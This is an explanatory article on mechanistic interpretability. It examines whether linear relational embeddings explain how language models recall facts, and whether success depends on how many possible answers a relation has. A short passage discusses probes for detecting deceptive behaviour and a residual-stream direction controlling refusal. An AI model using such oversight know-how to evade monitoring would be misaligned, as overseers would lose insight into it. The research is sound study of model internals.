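# Does interpretability coverage depend on output cardinality?

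## What is being decomposed, and how large its set of outputs is

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that studies a network's internal computations and how they give rise to its behaviour. Researchers hope to find a decomposition, an account of some piece of the computation as simpler steps whose intermediate results have a meaning.

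Researchers have found simple descriptions of some parts of language models but not others. One proposal is that the difference depends on how many different outputs a part can produce. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) suggested that facts whose answers are names of people or companies are hard to describe simply because there are so many possible answers. If this holds generally, interpretability would work best on the parts of a model that have few possible outputs, which would limit its use as a safety check. Testing the idea requires defining what the parts are, what counts as an output, and how to count outputs.

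### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model first converts each input token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 the vector has 768 entries, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

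These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer adds something to each vector and leaves the rest in place, so every token position has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final state is the original token vector plus the contributions of all the components, so a researcher can look at one contribution at a time.

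The two terms in the formula stand for attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" at one position and compares it with a "key" at each position it can draw on; the better the match, the more of that position's "value" the head adds to the stream. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and uses a second matrix to shrink the result to the size of the stream. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information, and MLP layers with transforming it and retrieving facts.

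After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a decoding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for GPT-2 and similar models. To write more than one token, the model appends the selected token to the input and runs again.

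*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier studies to describe the stages in which a model recalls the fact needed to complete a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". MLP layers add many of the person's attributes to the residual stream at the last token of the name. Information about which attribute is needed, here the instrument, moves to the final position, and attention heads extract the matching attribute, "trumpet". According to Hernandez and colleagues, the MLP layers finish adding attributes around the middle of the network.

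### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs). High accuracy means the activations carry the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also only return answers from the list its designer gave it.

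Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's activation to produce its output. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives an example with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and saves one component's activation, then runs the same sentence about the Colosseum and replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component has a causal role in producing the answer.

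A circuit is a subset of components and their connections that carries out one task. Researchers often find circuits by patching many connections and discarding those that hardly affect the output. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After the sequence A B C A B, it produces C. An early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A later head, at the second B, uses that information to find C.

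Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, $D(z)$ is the rebuilt vector, and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to keep most entries at zero. Researchers call the dictionary's directions features, and label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

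A lens translates an intermediate activation into tokens. The logit lens applies the final decoding matrix early, which shows the token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, multiplies the activation by an average derivative of the final state with respect to that layer, to show which tokens the activation tends to promote later. Lenses are open-vocabulary readouts, meaning nobody has to list the possible answers beforehand, but they show only one token at a time. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split so that the lens shows only "photo".

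### A mechanism as a function

To measure output size, we can ignore a mechanism's internals and treat it as a function. Its domain is the set of inputs it handles, its range is the set of outputs it can produce, and its output cardinality is the size of that range. The function doesn't specify how the mechanism computes its outputs. A short rule may be enough to compute a function with thousands of outputs, even though a function with only two may need a separately stored entry for every input.

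Hernandez and colleagues provide a dataset of 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. A relation is a type of fact that maps a subject to an object. For the relation "company CEO", the domain is a set of companies and the range is a set of people. Three relations in the dataset span most of the scale of range sizes: the gender people associate with a first name, the capital of a country, and the CEO of a company.

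Even here, "the range" is slightly ambiguous. The dataset has 24 capitals, about an eighth of the world's total. The tested range is smaller still, because Hernandez and colleagues score only the facts that the model gets right. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, that leaves 11 names, 16 countries and on average about 90 companies after eight examples are used in the prompt. The CEO relation, as tested on that model, therefore involved at most about 90 people, although the dataset lists 298 companies.

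### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The plainest measure is the number of distinct answers, $N$. It ignores how often each answer occurs, and a relation with a hundred possible answers of which one turns up 95 percent of the time is in practice close to a relation with a single answer. The effective number of outputs corrects for this. If answer $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, the entropy is

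$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and the effective number is $\exp(H)$. It equals $N$ when all answers are equally common and shrinks towards 1 as one of them takes over.

A third number, $k$, is the average number of subjects that share an answer, calculated as the number of examples divided by $N$. The fourth is the length of an answer in tokens.

| Relation | Subjects | Distinct answers $N$ | Effective number $\exp(H)$ | Subjects per answer $k$ | Typical answer |
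|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name gender | 19 | 2 | at most 2 | 9.5 | one common word |
| Country capital | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1.0 | a city name, one or more tokens |
| Company CEO | 298 | 284 to 298 | about 280 to 298 | 1.0 | a full name, usually several tokens |

The gender entry depends on how the 19 names divide. A ten-to-nine split gives an effective number of 2.00, and a fifteen-to-four split gives 1.67. For CEOs, Rohweder and colleagues report $k$ as 1.0 to one decimal place, so $N$ must be at least 284. The table's effective number for CEOs assumes that nobody runs more than two of the companies.

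Capitals and CEOs have the same $k$, but one relation has about twelve times as many distinct answers as the other. Two relations can also have the same number of distinct answers but different values of $k$. Rohweder and colleagues list $k = 63.6$ for the sport an athlete plays and $k = 189.4$ for the continent a landmark stands on. Dividing the number of examples by $k$ gives five distinct answers in both cases. The landmark relation has the higher $k$ only because the dataset contains three times as many landmarks as athletes. A correlation between $k$ and a measure of success therefore partly reflects how many examples were collected.

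Answers longer than one token cause trouble because the standard test on these relations compares only the first token. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, note that such a test cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". How much this matters depends on the model. Among the answers that Chanin and colleagues kept for testing, after dropping facts the model got wrong and one-to-one relations such as capitals, 98 percent were a single token for GPT-J but only 72 percent for Llama2-7b.

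When answers share a first token, the number of distinct outputs being tested is smaller than the number of distinct answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that 61 percent of the distinct answers in the "person's mother" relation begin with the same token as some other answer in it. The relation between people and their universities is a more extreme case. It has 69 distinct answers for 91 people, but the model they studied, OLMo-3-7B, outputs "University" as its first token for 54 of the 91. Even if the other 37 first tokens were all different, the effective number of outputs would be only about 8.5. A constant guess of "University" would match the model 59 percent of the time, which equals the faithfulness (the rate of agreement with the full model) that Rohweder and colleagues report for a linear approximation of this relation. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026)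 warns more generally that agreement scores can look high when the model and its approximation both often produce the same default token.

The problem is worse for years. OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". On two relations about US presidents, the model and the approximation both output the bare space every time, so faithfulness was 1.000, but there was effectively only one output to predict. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

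### Three senses of coverage

"Coverage" also has several meanings, and whether it depends on output size is a different question for each. It can mean the share of a model's mechanisms that a method can explain, the share of its concepts that a method can find, or the share of its behaviours that a method can detect.

For mechanisms, the question is whether a computation gets harder to decompose as its set of possible outputs grows, other things being equal. For concepts, it is whether a method misses more of them when they come from a very large set, such as individual people, than when they come from a smaller one, such as countries. For behaviours such as deception, it is whether detection gets worse when the behaviour can take many forms, or when an overseer needs to recover specific content from a vast number of possibilities.

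Only the last of these shares has a denominator we can write down, because an auditor can at least list behaviours to look for, while nobody has a full inventory of a large model's mechanisms or concepts. Barez and colleagues also complain that papers often present selected examples and may omit failures and coverage statistics. The survey proposes a narrower metric called "behavioural coverage", which is the fraction of prompts for one behaviour on which intervening on the identified components changes the output by more than a set threshold.

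A tool can do well in one sense and badly in another because the three senses require different kinds of knowledge. Kendiukhov distinguishes between asking whether a network encodes a property, which component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm connects input to output. Detection may need only an answer to the first question. A probe that reliably flags false statements would cover that behaviour without explaining how the model produces it, and the probe would still output only yes or no however many different falsehoods the model could produce. An SAE can supply millions of features, many with sensible labels, without showing how the model combines them into an answer. A circuit may explain one task in detail and be useless for a similar one.

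Failures don't automatically carry over either. Researchers can detect that a model is retrieving a person's name without knowing how it gets from a company to the name of its CEO. Conversely, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the direction captures everything about how the model represents refusal, since other structures that affect refusal may remain unidentified.

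## Relations a linear map can read, and those it cannot

Hernandez and colleagues found the problem with CEOs while testing an old idea about how networks might represent relations. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) treated each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying a person's vector by the "father" matrix should give roughly the vector of that person's father. In one toy problem, the concepts were the numbers 0 to 9 and the relations were operations such as "+3", with 0 following 9. The learned vectors formed a ring, and each operation became a rotation of that ring. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, the system completed the other 20 correctly.

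Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices together so that multiplication would work. Nobody trains language models this way, since they only learn to predict the next token. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether language models end up with something similar anyway. If so, one matrix and one offset vector per relation could stand in for most of the network between the subject and the answer. They call such a stand-in a linear relational embedding, or LRE. (Strictly speaking the offset makes it affine rather than linear, but most of the literature says "linear".)

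### From many layers to one matrix

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some chosen layer, and let $o$ be the final-layer state that the model decodes into "trumpet". Everything the network does in between defines a function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the text around the subject. $F$ runs through many attention and MLP layers, so it is far from linear overall. But a smooth function looks linear close up, and near one particular subject $s_0$

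$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J_0\,(s - s_0).$$

Here $J_0$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $s_0$. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the output changes when the $j$-th number of the input does. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian has almost 17 million entries. Multiplying out the bracket separates the part that depends on the subject from the part that doesn't:

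$$F(s,c) \approx J_0\,s + \big[F(s_0,c) - J_0\,s_0\big].$$

So far this is an approximation around one musician, with no guarantee that it works for another. Hernandez and colleagues compute both parts at eight subjects of the same relation and take averages:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i,c_i) - J_i\,s_i\big].$$

For each example, the prompt first lists the other seven as completed facts, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with another plausible word. The averages are good estimates if the model's departures from linearity cancel out across subjects, in both slope and value. The experiments partly test this assumption.

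The averaged $W$ turns out to be too small. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation, so the Jacobian may give the right direction of change but the wrong magnitude. To measure the error, Hernandez and colleagues tracked how much the model's output really changes on the way from one subject to another, and compared that with the change $W$ predicts. The real change was about 2.5 times larger for athletes' sports and 4.2 times larger for capitals. They therefore multiply $W$ by a constant:

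$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

Rohweder and colleagues explain that the offset $b$ contains the model's average output for the eight examples. Without the correction, the subject's own contribution can be too weak, so this average dominates and the LRE returns much the same answer for every subject. The scores on GPT-J fit this explanation. With $\beta = 0$, the LRE ignores the subject but still matches the model 17 percent of the time, averaged over relations. It matches 43 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, the plain first-order approximation, and 59 percent with $\beta = 2.25$. Hernandez and colleagues use 2.25 for every relation on GPT-J rather than tuning it for each one.

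The offset matters more for some relations than for others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in GPT-J, dropping the offset lowers agreement from 95 to 90 percent for word-form relations such as plurals, but from 61 to 40 percent for other relations.

### Two tests

The first test is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same token first:

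$$\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s,c))_t.$$

$D$ is the model's decoding step and $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary, so the LRE's prediction isn't limited to a list of candidate answers. Hernandez and colleagues keep only facts that the model gets right, so an LRE prediction that agrees with the model is also correct, at least for the first token.

Only that first token counts, so for CEOs the LRE has to map a company to the first token of the CEO's first name. Under GPT-J's tokenizer, the names of the 287 distinct CEOs in the dataset start with 208 different tokens, and those of the 968 distinct fathers start with only 400. Shared first tokens should make these relations easier to score well on, so they can't be the reason for the low scores below. The test may still miss some of what an LRE captures, because an LRE that captured a lot about the right person but ranked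 the wrong first name highest would get no credit.

The second test, causality, uses the map in reverse. Suppose the model's final state is $o$ for Miles Davis and $o'$ for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. If the LRE held exactly for both, subtracting one equation from the other would cancel $b$ and leave $o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$. Solving for the difference between the subjects gives a recipe for making the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist. Hernandez and colleagues add

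$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

to his vector and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. They leave out a factor of $1/\beta$ that the algebra calls for, because larger edits work better.

A full inverse of $W$ works badly because $W$ shrinks some directions almost to nothing. The inverse magnifies those directions enormously, so the noise in them overwhelms everything else. Hernandez and colleagues keep only the directions that $W$ transmits most strongly, from 17 for the gender of a name to 243 for antonyms.

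### What the maps could and couldn't read

Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, 8 are about common sense, 6 are about words and 7 are about stereotypes, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer at which to read the subject, then repeated the experiment 24 times with different sets of eight examples. Most results are for GPT-J, and they used GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B as checks.

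Their main result is that 48 percent of the relations have a robust LRE, which corresponds to the 22 of 46 individually scored relations with faithfulness of at least 0.60. Lowering the cutoff to 0.50 would raise the count to 31 of 46, or 67 percent. The table lists some of the scores on GPT-J.

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
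| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Product's maker | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Adjective superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Company CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

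A faithfulness of 0.80 is less impressive for gender than it would be for capitals, because a constant guess already does well on gender but is almost always wrong on capitals. However, the capital score is based on only 16 test countries per trial, so each country accounts for about six percentage points.

Changing the prompt's wording made little difference. Capitals stayed between 84 and 87 percent across four phrasings, sports between 78 and 81 percent across three, and occupations between 41 and 46 percent across three.

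The choice of layer makes more difference. Hernandez and colleagues could read an athlete's sport from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, after which faithfulness collapsed. They suspect that later layers discard information about the current word to prepare the next one. In support of this, the collapse disappeared when they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came right after the athlete's name.

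No choice of layer helped with CEOs, and neither did other linear methods. Hernandez and colleagues tried decoding the subject's vector directly, adding a fixed vector to it, fitting a linear regression to eight examples, and applying an LRE to the subject before the early layers had processed it. None of these exceeded 6 percent on company CEO. GPT-J can correctly name the CEOs of dozens of companies, so missing facts don't explain the failures.

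The ranking of relations is fairly stable across models. GPT-J's scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's, although the correlation between GPT-2-XL's and LLaMA-13B's is only 0.58. Three years later, Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread on OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers.

The relations that a linear map reads worst tend to have people or companies as answers, so their ranges are large. Hernandez and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that the model "cannot reliably linearly encode" so many answers within one layer. The model may instead rely on something more complicated, possibly spread over several layers.

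They didn't test this conjecture. A test would compare relations that differ in range size but are alike in other respects, such as how often the facts occur in training text or how easily the answer can be guessed from the subject. Their results make the conjecture look incomplete. The relation between products and the companies that make them has only 30 distinct answers in the dataset, about the same as the number of occupations, yet its faithfulness is just 0.31. Superlatives have more than twice as many answers, and their faithfulness is 0.93. Rohweder and colleagues later found that the number of subjects per answer accounts for part of the variation in faithfulness.

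### Why edits work where predictions fail

Average causality on GPT-J is 0.81 and average faithfulness is 0.59, even though both tests use the same $W$. Edits succeed more often than predictions for all 46 relations except comparatives and the constellations of stars. For company CEO, edits succeed 31 percent of the time and predictions 6 percent.

Part of the reason is that editing is easier than predicting. To predict a company's CEO, the LRE must compute the answer from the company's vector. For an edit, the researchers supply the final state $o'$ for the desired CEO, which they get by running the model on that person's company. The LRE is then used only to find a change to the input that moves the output toward $o'$. The offset $b$ cancels in this calculation, so errors in it don't affect the edit. The rest of the network also still runs after the edit, and its nonlinear layers can turn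 a roughly correct vector into the right token, whereas an LRE prediction goes straight to the decoding step.

The settings also favour edits. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of retained directions for each relation to maximise causality. The faithfulness scores therefore come from the layers where edits work best, which may not be the layers where predictions work best. The edits also omit the factor of $1/\beta$, which makes them 2.25 times as large as the LRE implies.

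Calling a relation like company CEO "not linear" means that a single affine map, estimated from eight examples, doesn't reproduce the model's top token across the relation. $W$ can still contain information about companies and CEOs. Without such information, it would be hard to explain how nearly a third of the edits put one chosen name at the top of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

But successful edits are weaker evidence of linearity than they may seem, because derivatives show which way to push the input of almost any smooth function, however complicated, to get a desired output. These edits are a bit more informative because $W$ comes from other subjects and has to carry over to a new one. Hernandez and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the edits simply write the answer into the subject's position. Replacing $s$ with either $o'$ or the decoding vector for the new answer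 gave different results from the edits. On the relations they plotted, the edits closely matched the effect of replacing the whole subject vector with the other subject's.

Chanin and colleagues also used the inverted map to classify subjects. They ran answers backwards through it to get one direction per answer, for example "located in France", and assigned each subject to the direction it matched best. This was right 81 percent of the time on Llama2-7b, against 73 percent for a standard linear classifier trained on the same activations. Accuracy was only 74 percent when they used just the first token and the final layer, so using all of an answer's tokens and an earlier layer helped considerably. Some of the failures measured by faithfulness may therefore come from comparing only first tokens at the last layer. Their method needs several subjects per answer, though, so it can't show whether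 this explains the failures for CEOs.

### What an LRE does and doesn't explain

Even a faithful LRE is a limited explanation. It replaces many layers with one step, and that step consists of millions of numbers without individual meanings. It is also not always specific to its relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps for all 47 relations and applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on relations they were not fitted to. For instance, the map for the gender of an occupation also worked for the gender associated with a university degree. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties such as "gender" or "country of X".

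For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, Rohweder and colleagues combined the offset $b$ from the capital relation's LRE with the term $\beta W s$ from the largest-city relation's LRE. This hybrid produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital LRE, while the offset alone produced none. The offset seems to largely determine which relation the output reflects, and the matrix term seems to supply general information about the country.

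Failures are harder to interpret, because an LRE can fail even where a good linear map exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce two models' answers to questions about sentences. The probes closely matched both models on whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.90. LREs failed on this question, although it has only three possible answers, and came close to the probes only on whether a sentence is true. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probes learned from thousands of sentences and the two methods used different prompts, but it does show that a low LRE score can result from a poor estimate of the map. Valer and colleagues also found that LRE results depend heavily on the choice of $\beta$.

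A probe of this kind doesn't work for the CEO relation, because it needs many examples of each answer and almost every CEO occurs only once. Regression onto the answer's vector avoids that problem. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* describes such maps for four newer models. Each map is fitted to three quarters of a relation's facts and scored on the remaining quarter by how much closer it brings the subject's vector to the answer's. The score is 0.62 for company CEO and 0.69 for father, compared with 0.94 for a landmark's country. People's names still score lower, but landmarks score far higher than their faithfulness of 0.36 on GPT-J would suggest. It is unclear how much of this is due to the method, because the models and the measure changed too.

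A relation may also be unreadable by any linear map even when the subject's vector contains enough information to answer the question. An experiment in *Patchscopes* (2024) used GPT-J and the same dataset. The researchers took the vector at the end of a company's name in an unrelated sentence, pasted it over a placeholder in a new prompt asking for the CEO, and had the model generate 20 tokens. The correct name appeared 47.8 percent of the time, while a linear classifier was correct 5.0 percent of the time.

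The gap overstates the advantage of pasting the vector over using the classifier. The classifier could only choose among CEOs in its training examples, which made success nearly impossible, while pasting the vector counted as a success if the name appeared anywhere in the 20 tokens for at least one target layer. Still, one vector from one layer was often enough for the rest of the model to produce the CEO's name. The vector may not contain the name explicitly, since later layers might use it to look the name up.

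None of this gives a simple account of how the model finds CEOs, but the LRE's failure doesn't rule one out. Some short rules aren't affine. For example, no affine map reproduces "output 1 if exactly one of two switches is on". The model could similarly get from company to CEO in a few understandable steps with a nonlinear operation between them, or by using different linear maps for different groups of companies. The 6 percent that Hernandez and colleagues report applies only to the family of descriptions they tested, single affine maps.

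## Whether range size or something that comes with it explains the failures

The company-to-CEO and country-to-capital relations differ in more than the number of possible answers. Countries are better known than most companies, and text that mentions France often mentions Paris too, while a typical company probably appears with its CEO much less often. These differences tend to come with a large range, because a list of several hundred people has to include many obscure ones. Any of them could explain why a linear relational embedding (LRE) recovers capitals well and CEOs badly.

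### What the model associates with a name

Rohweder and colleagues propose that an LRE works when the model already associates the answer with the subject before anyone asks for it. They call this salience, and they measure it with a readout that never sees the relation. The readout, which they call an entity lens, uses the neutral prompt "{} is known for" with a name in the gap. They take a few reference entities of the same type as the subject (other countries, say), compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of the rest of the network at each one, and apply it to the difference between the subject's vector $s$ and the reference's vector $s_i$:

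$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s - s_i).$$

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues then find the rank of the token that the model gives when someone actually asks the question. A relation's score is the median of $-\log_{10}(\text{rank})$ over its subjects. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for CEOs.

Across 28 relations, this score has a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 whichever type of subject is left out.

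The result is weaker on other models, with a correlation of 0.43 on GPT-J and between 0.50 and 0.69 on the other five. On GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, the plain logit lens, which needs no Jacobians, predicts faithfulness better than the entity lens does. The correlation also depends heavily on the prompt. On Qwen3-8B it was only 0.34 with the prompt used for OLMo, so Rohweder and colleagues tried other wordings, which gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The 0.66 they report for this model comes from adding a line break before the original prompt.

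This comparison may also be partly circular, because the entity lens and the LRE both multiply a subject's vector by an averaged Jacobian and could succeed and fail together for reasons unrelated to salience. Rohweder and colleagues also measured salience without a Jacobian, by letting the model write freely about each subject and counting how often a distinctive word from the correct answer appeared. The word appeared for 96 percent of cities when the answer was the city's country, 29 percent of countries when it was the capital, and 11 percent of people when it was the person's father. For the 14 relations with such counts, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.70 between this measure and faithfulness, which makes circularity less of a concern.

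Salience is much worse at predicting which facts within a relation an LRE gets right. The median correlation is 0.235, and for some relations it is negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to defects in the dataset, such as ambiguous names. They may be right, but for now the evidence for salience comes mostly from comparing whole relations, which differ in many other ways.

### Subjects per answer and number of answers

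Rohweder and colleagues also tested whether cardinality explains the differences, using the number of subjects per answer ($k$) as their measure. On its own, $k$ correlates only weakly with faithfulness ($\rho = 0.355$, $p = 0.064$). Controlling for $k$ slightly strengthens the lens's correlation, to 0.757.

However, $k$ does predict where the lens goes wrong. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line to faithfulness against lens score and measured how far above or below the line each relation falls. These signed errors rise with $k$ ($\rho = 0.60$, $p = 0.001$). Father, mother and CEO, where almost every answer belongs to a single subject, fall 38, 30 and 26 percentage points below the line. Their faithfulness is 5 to 7 percent, close to the minimum. The relation between landmarks and their continents, with 189 subjects per answer, is 24 points above the line.

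$k$ doesn't measure range size, so the weak correlation of 0.355 doesn't show that range size hardly matters. Capitals have the same $k$ as CEOs but only 24 possible answers, and the LRE matches the model on seven of eight test countries.

The number of distinct answers is a better measure, and it can be calculated from $k$ and the example counts that Christ and colleagues list. Across all 28 relations, it has a rank correlation of about −0.70 with faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B. This is almost as strong as the lens's correlation and twice as strong as $k$'s. Without the father, mother and CEO relations, it is still about −0.57.

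The pattern is easiest to see among relations with roughly one subject per answer ($k$ of 1.0 or 1.1).

| Relation | Distinct answers (approximate) | Faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| President's election year | 17 | 0.79 |
| Singer's band | 21 | 0.86 |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Pokémon's evolution | 44 | 0.32 |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 87 | 0.30 |
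| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 0.50 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.05 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.07 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 |

In this table, every relation with more than 40 answers scores 0.50 or lower, and every relation with fewer than 25 scores 0.79 or higher. The smallest relations have very few test examples, so their exact scores are unreliable, but the gap between the two groups is large. The gap supports the conjecture of Hernandez and colleagues better than anything in their own analysis does.

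Range size and salience both seem to matter. Currencies have about as many distinct answers as capitals (23) but are about as far down the lens's ranking as CEOs. Faithfulness drops from 0.88 for capitals to 0.40 for currencies, with range size nearly constant, and then to 0.05 for CEOs, with salience nearly constant. Partial correlations over all 28 relations are consistent with this. Faithfulness has a partial correlation of about 0.60 with the lens score when the number of answers is held fixed, and about −0.53 with the number of answers when the lens score is held fixed.

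### How often the facts appear in training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They searched the roughly two trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts of how often the two appeared in the same document. They compared each relation's average count with its causality score, the success rate of edits made with the LRE.

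The correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations tended to have causality above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

Merullo and colleagues tested eight versions of the OLMo models saved during training. A relation's set of answers stays the same throughout training, so range size can't explain why its LRE improves. The frequency threshold held at every stage, and relations that passed it early tended to have good LREs early. Merullo and colleagues still make no causal claim, since that would require retraining models on altered data.

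The constellation results fit a frequency explanation better than a range explanation. The dataset has only about 31 constellations, but a star and its constellation appear together just 21 times on average. OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84 percent of the time when given five examples, yet only 44 percent of edits succeed. In the final models, constellations do even worse than CEOs on this test. It isn't clear how the model recalls them.

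Rohweder and colleagues made a small comparison within one relation by adding 13 countries to the nine in the dataset whose capital isn't their largest city. OLMo got all 22 capitals right, but the LRE got seven of the original nine and only five of the 13 additions, which are rarer in text. The relation was the same for both groups, which differed only in how well known the countries were.

Frequency predicts faithfulness less well than it predicts causality. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and the number of documents that contain both subject and object. The correlation with the object's own frequency is higher, at 0.57. The comparison with Merullo and colleagues isn't exact, because the model, the counting method and the type of correlation all differ. Edits are also an easier test than predictions, and frequency may help more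 on the easier test. The object's frequency is also hard to separate from range size, because relations with few answers often have countries, languages or sports as answers, and these words are common.

A model's training can affect how well probes work even when the question and its possible answers stay the same. Valer and colleagues asked models which of 20 languages a sentence was written in. Their linear probes reproduced Llama-3.1's answers with an F1 score of 0.98, but scored only 0.62 on Gemma-2, a smaller model trained mostly on English.

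### Shared properties and simple rules

Cross-relation tests by Christ and colleagues suggest a different reason why some relations are easy. If linear maps extract coarse properties, they can read "country" because the model represents that property for many kinds of things. Consistent with this, maps scored zero on relations that shared no broad property with their own relation. No comparable property connects a company to one particular person.

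This is plausible, but the cross-relation tests mainly describe the maps that work and don't show why the CEO map fails. The interchangeable gender maps are also weaker evidence than they seem. They score only around 0.65, and a map that always returned the same one of the two possible answers could score about 0.5.

The same tests do help explain why superlatives, with 79 answers, are so easy. The map for a word's first letter also works well on superlatives, probably because many begin with the same token as the adjective. Getting from "small" to "smallest" then mostly means copying the first token, so the size of the range hardly matters.

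Arithmetic is a clearer case. Christ and colleagues built relations such as "number plus 6", which has 195 subjects and a different answer for each. They trained a compact model on some of 50 addition and subtraction relations to produce a linear map from a relation's description, then tested it on the rest. Its maps for the held-out relations gave the correct answer 96 percent of the time on average. The range of "number plus 6" is eight times the size of the one for capitals, and the LRE for capitals does worse, though sums follow a rule, unlike the names of CEOs.

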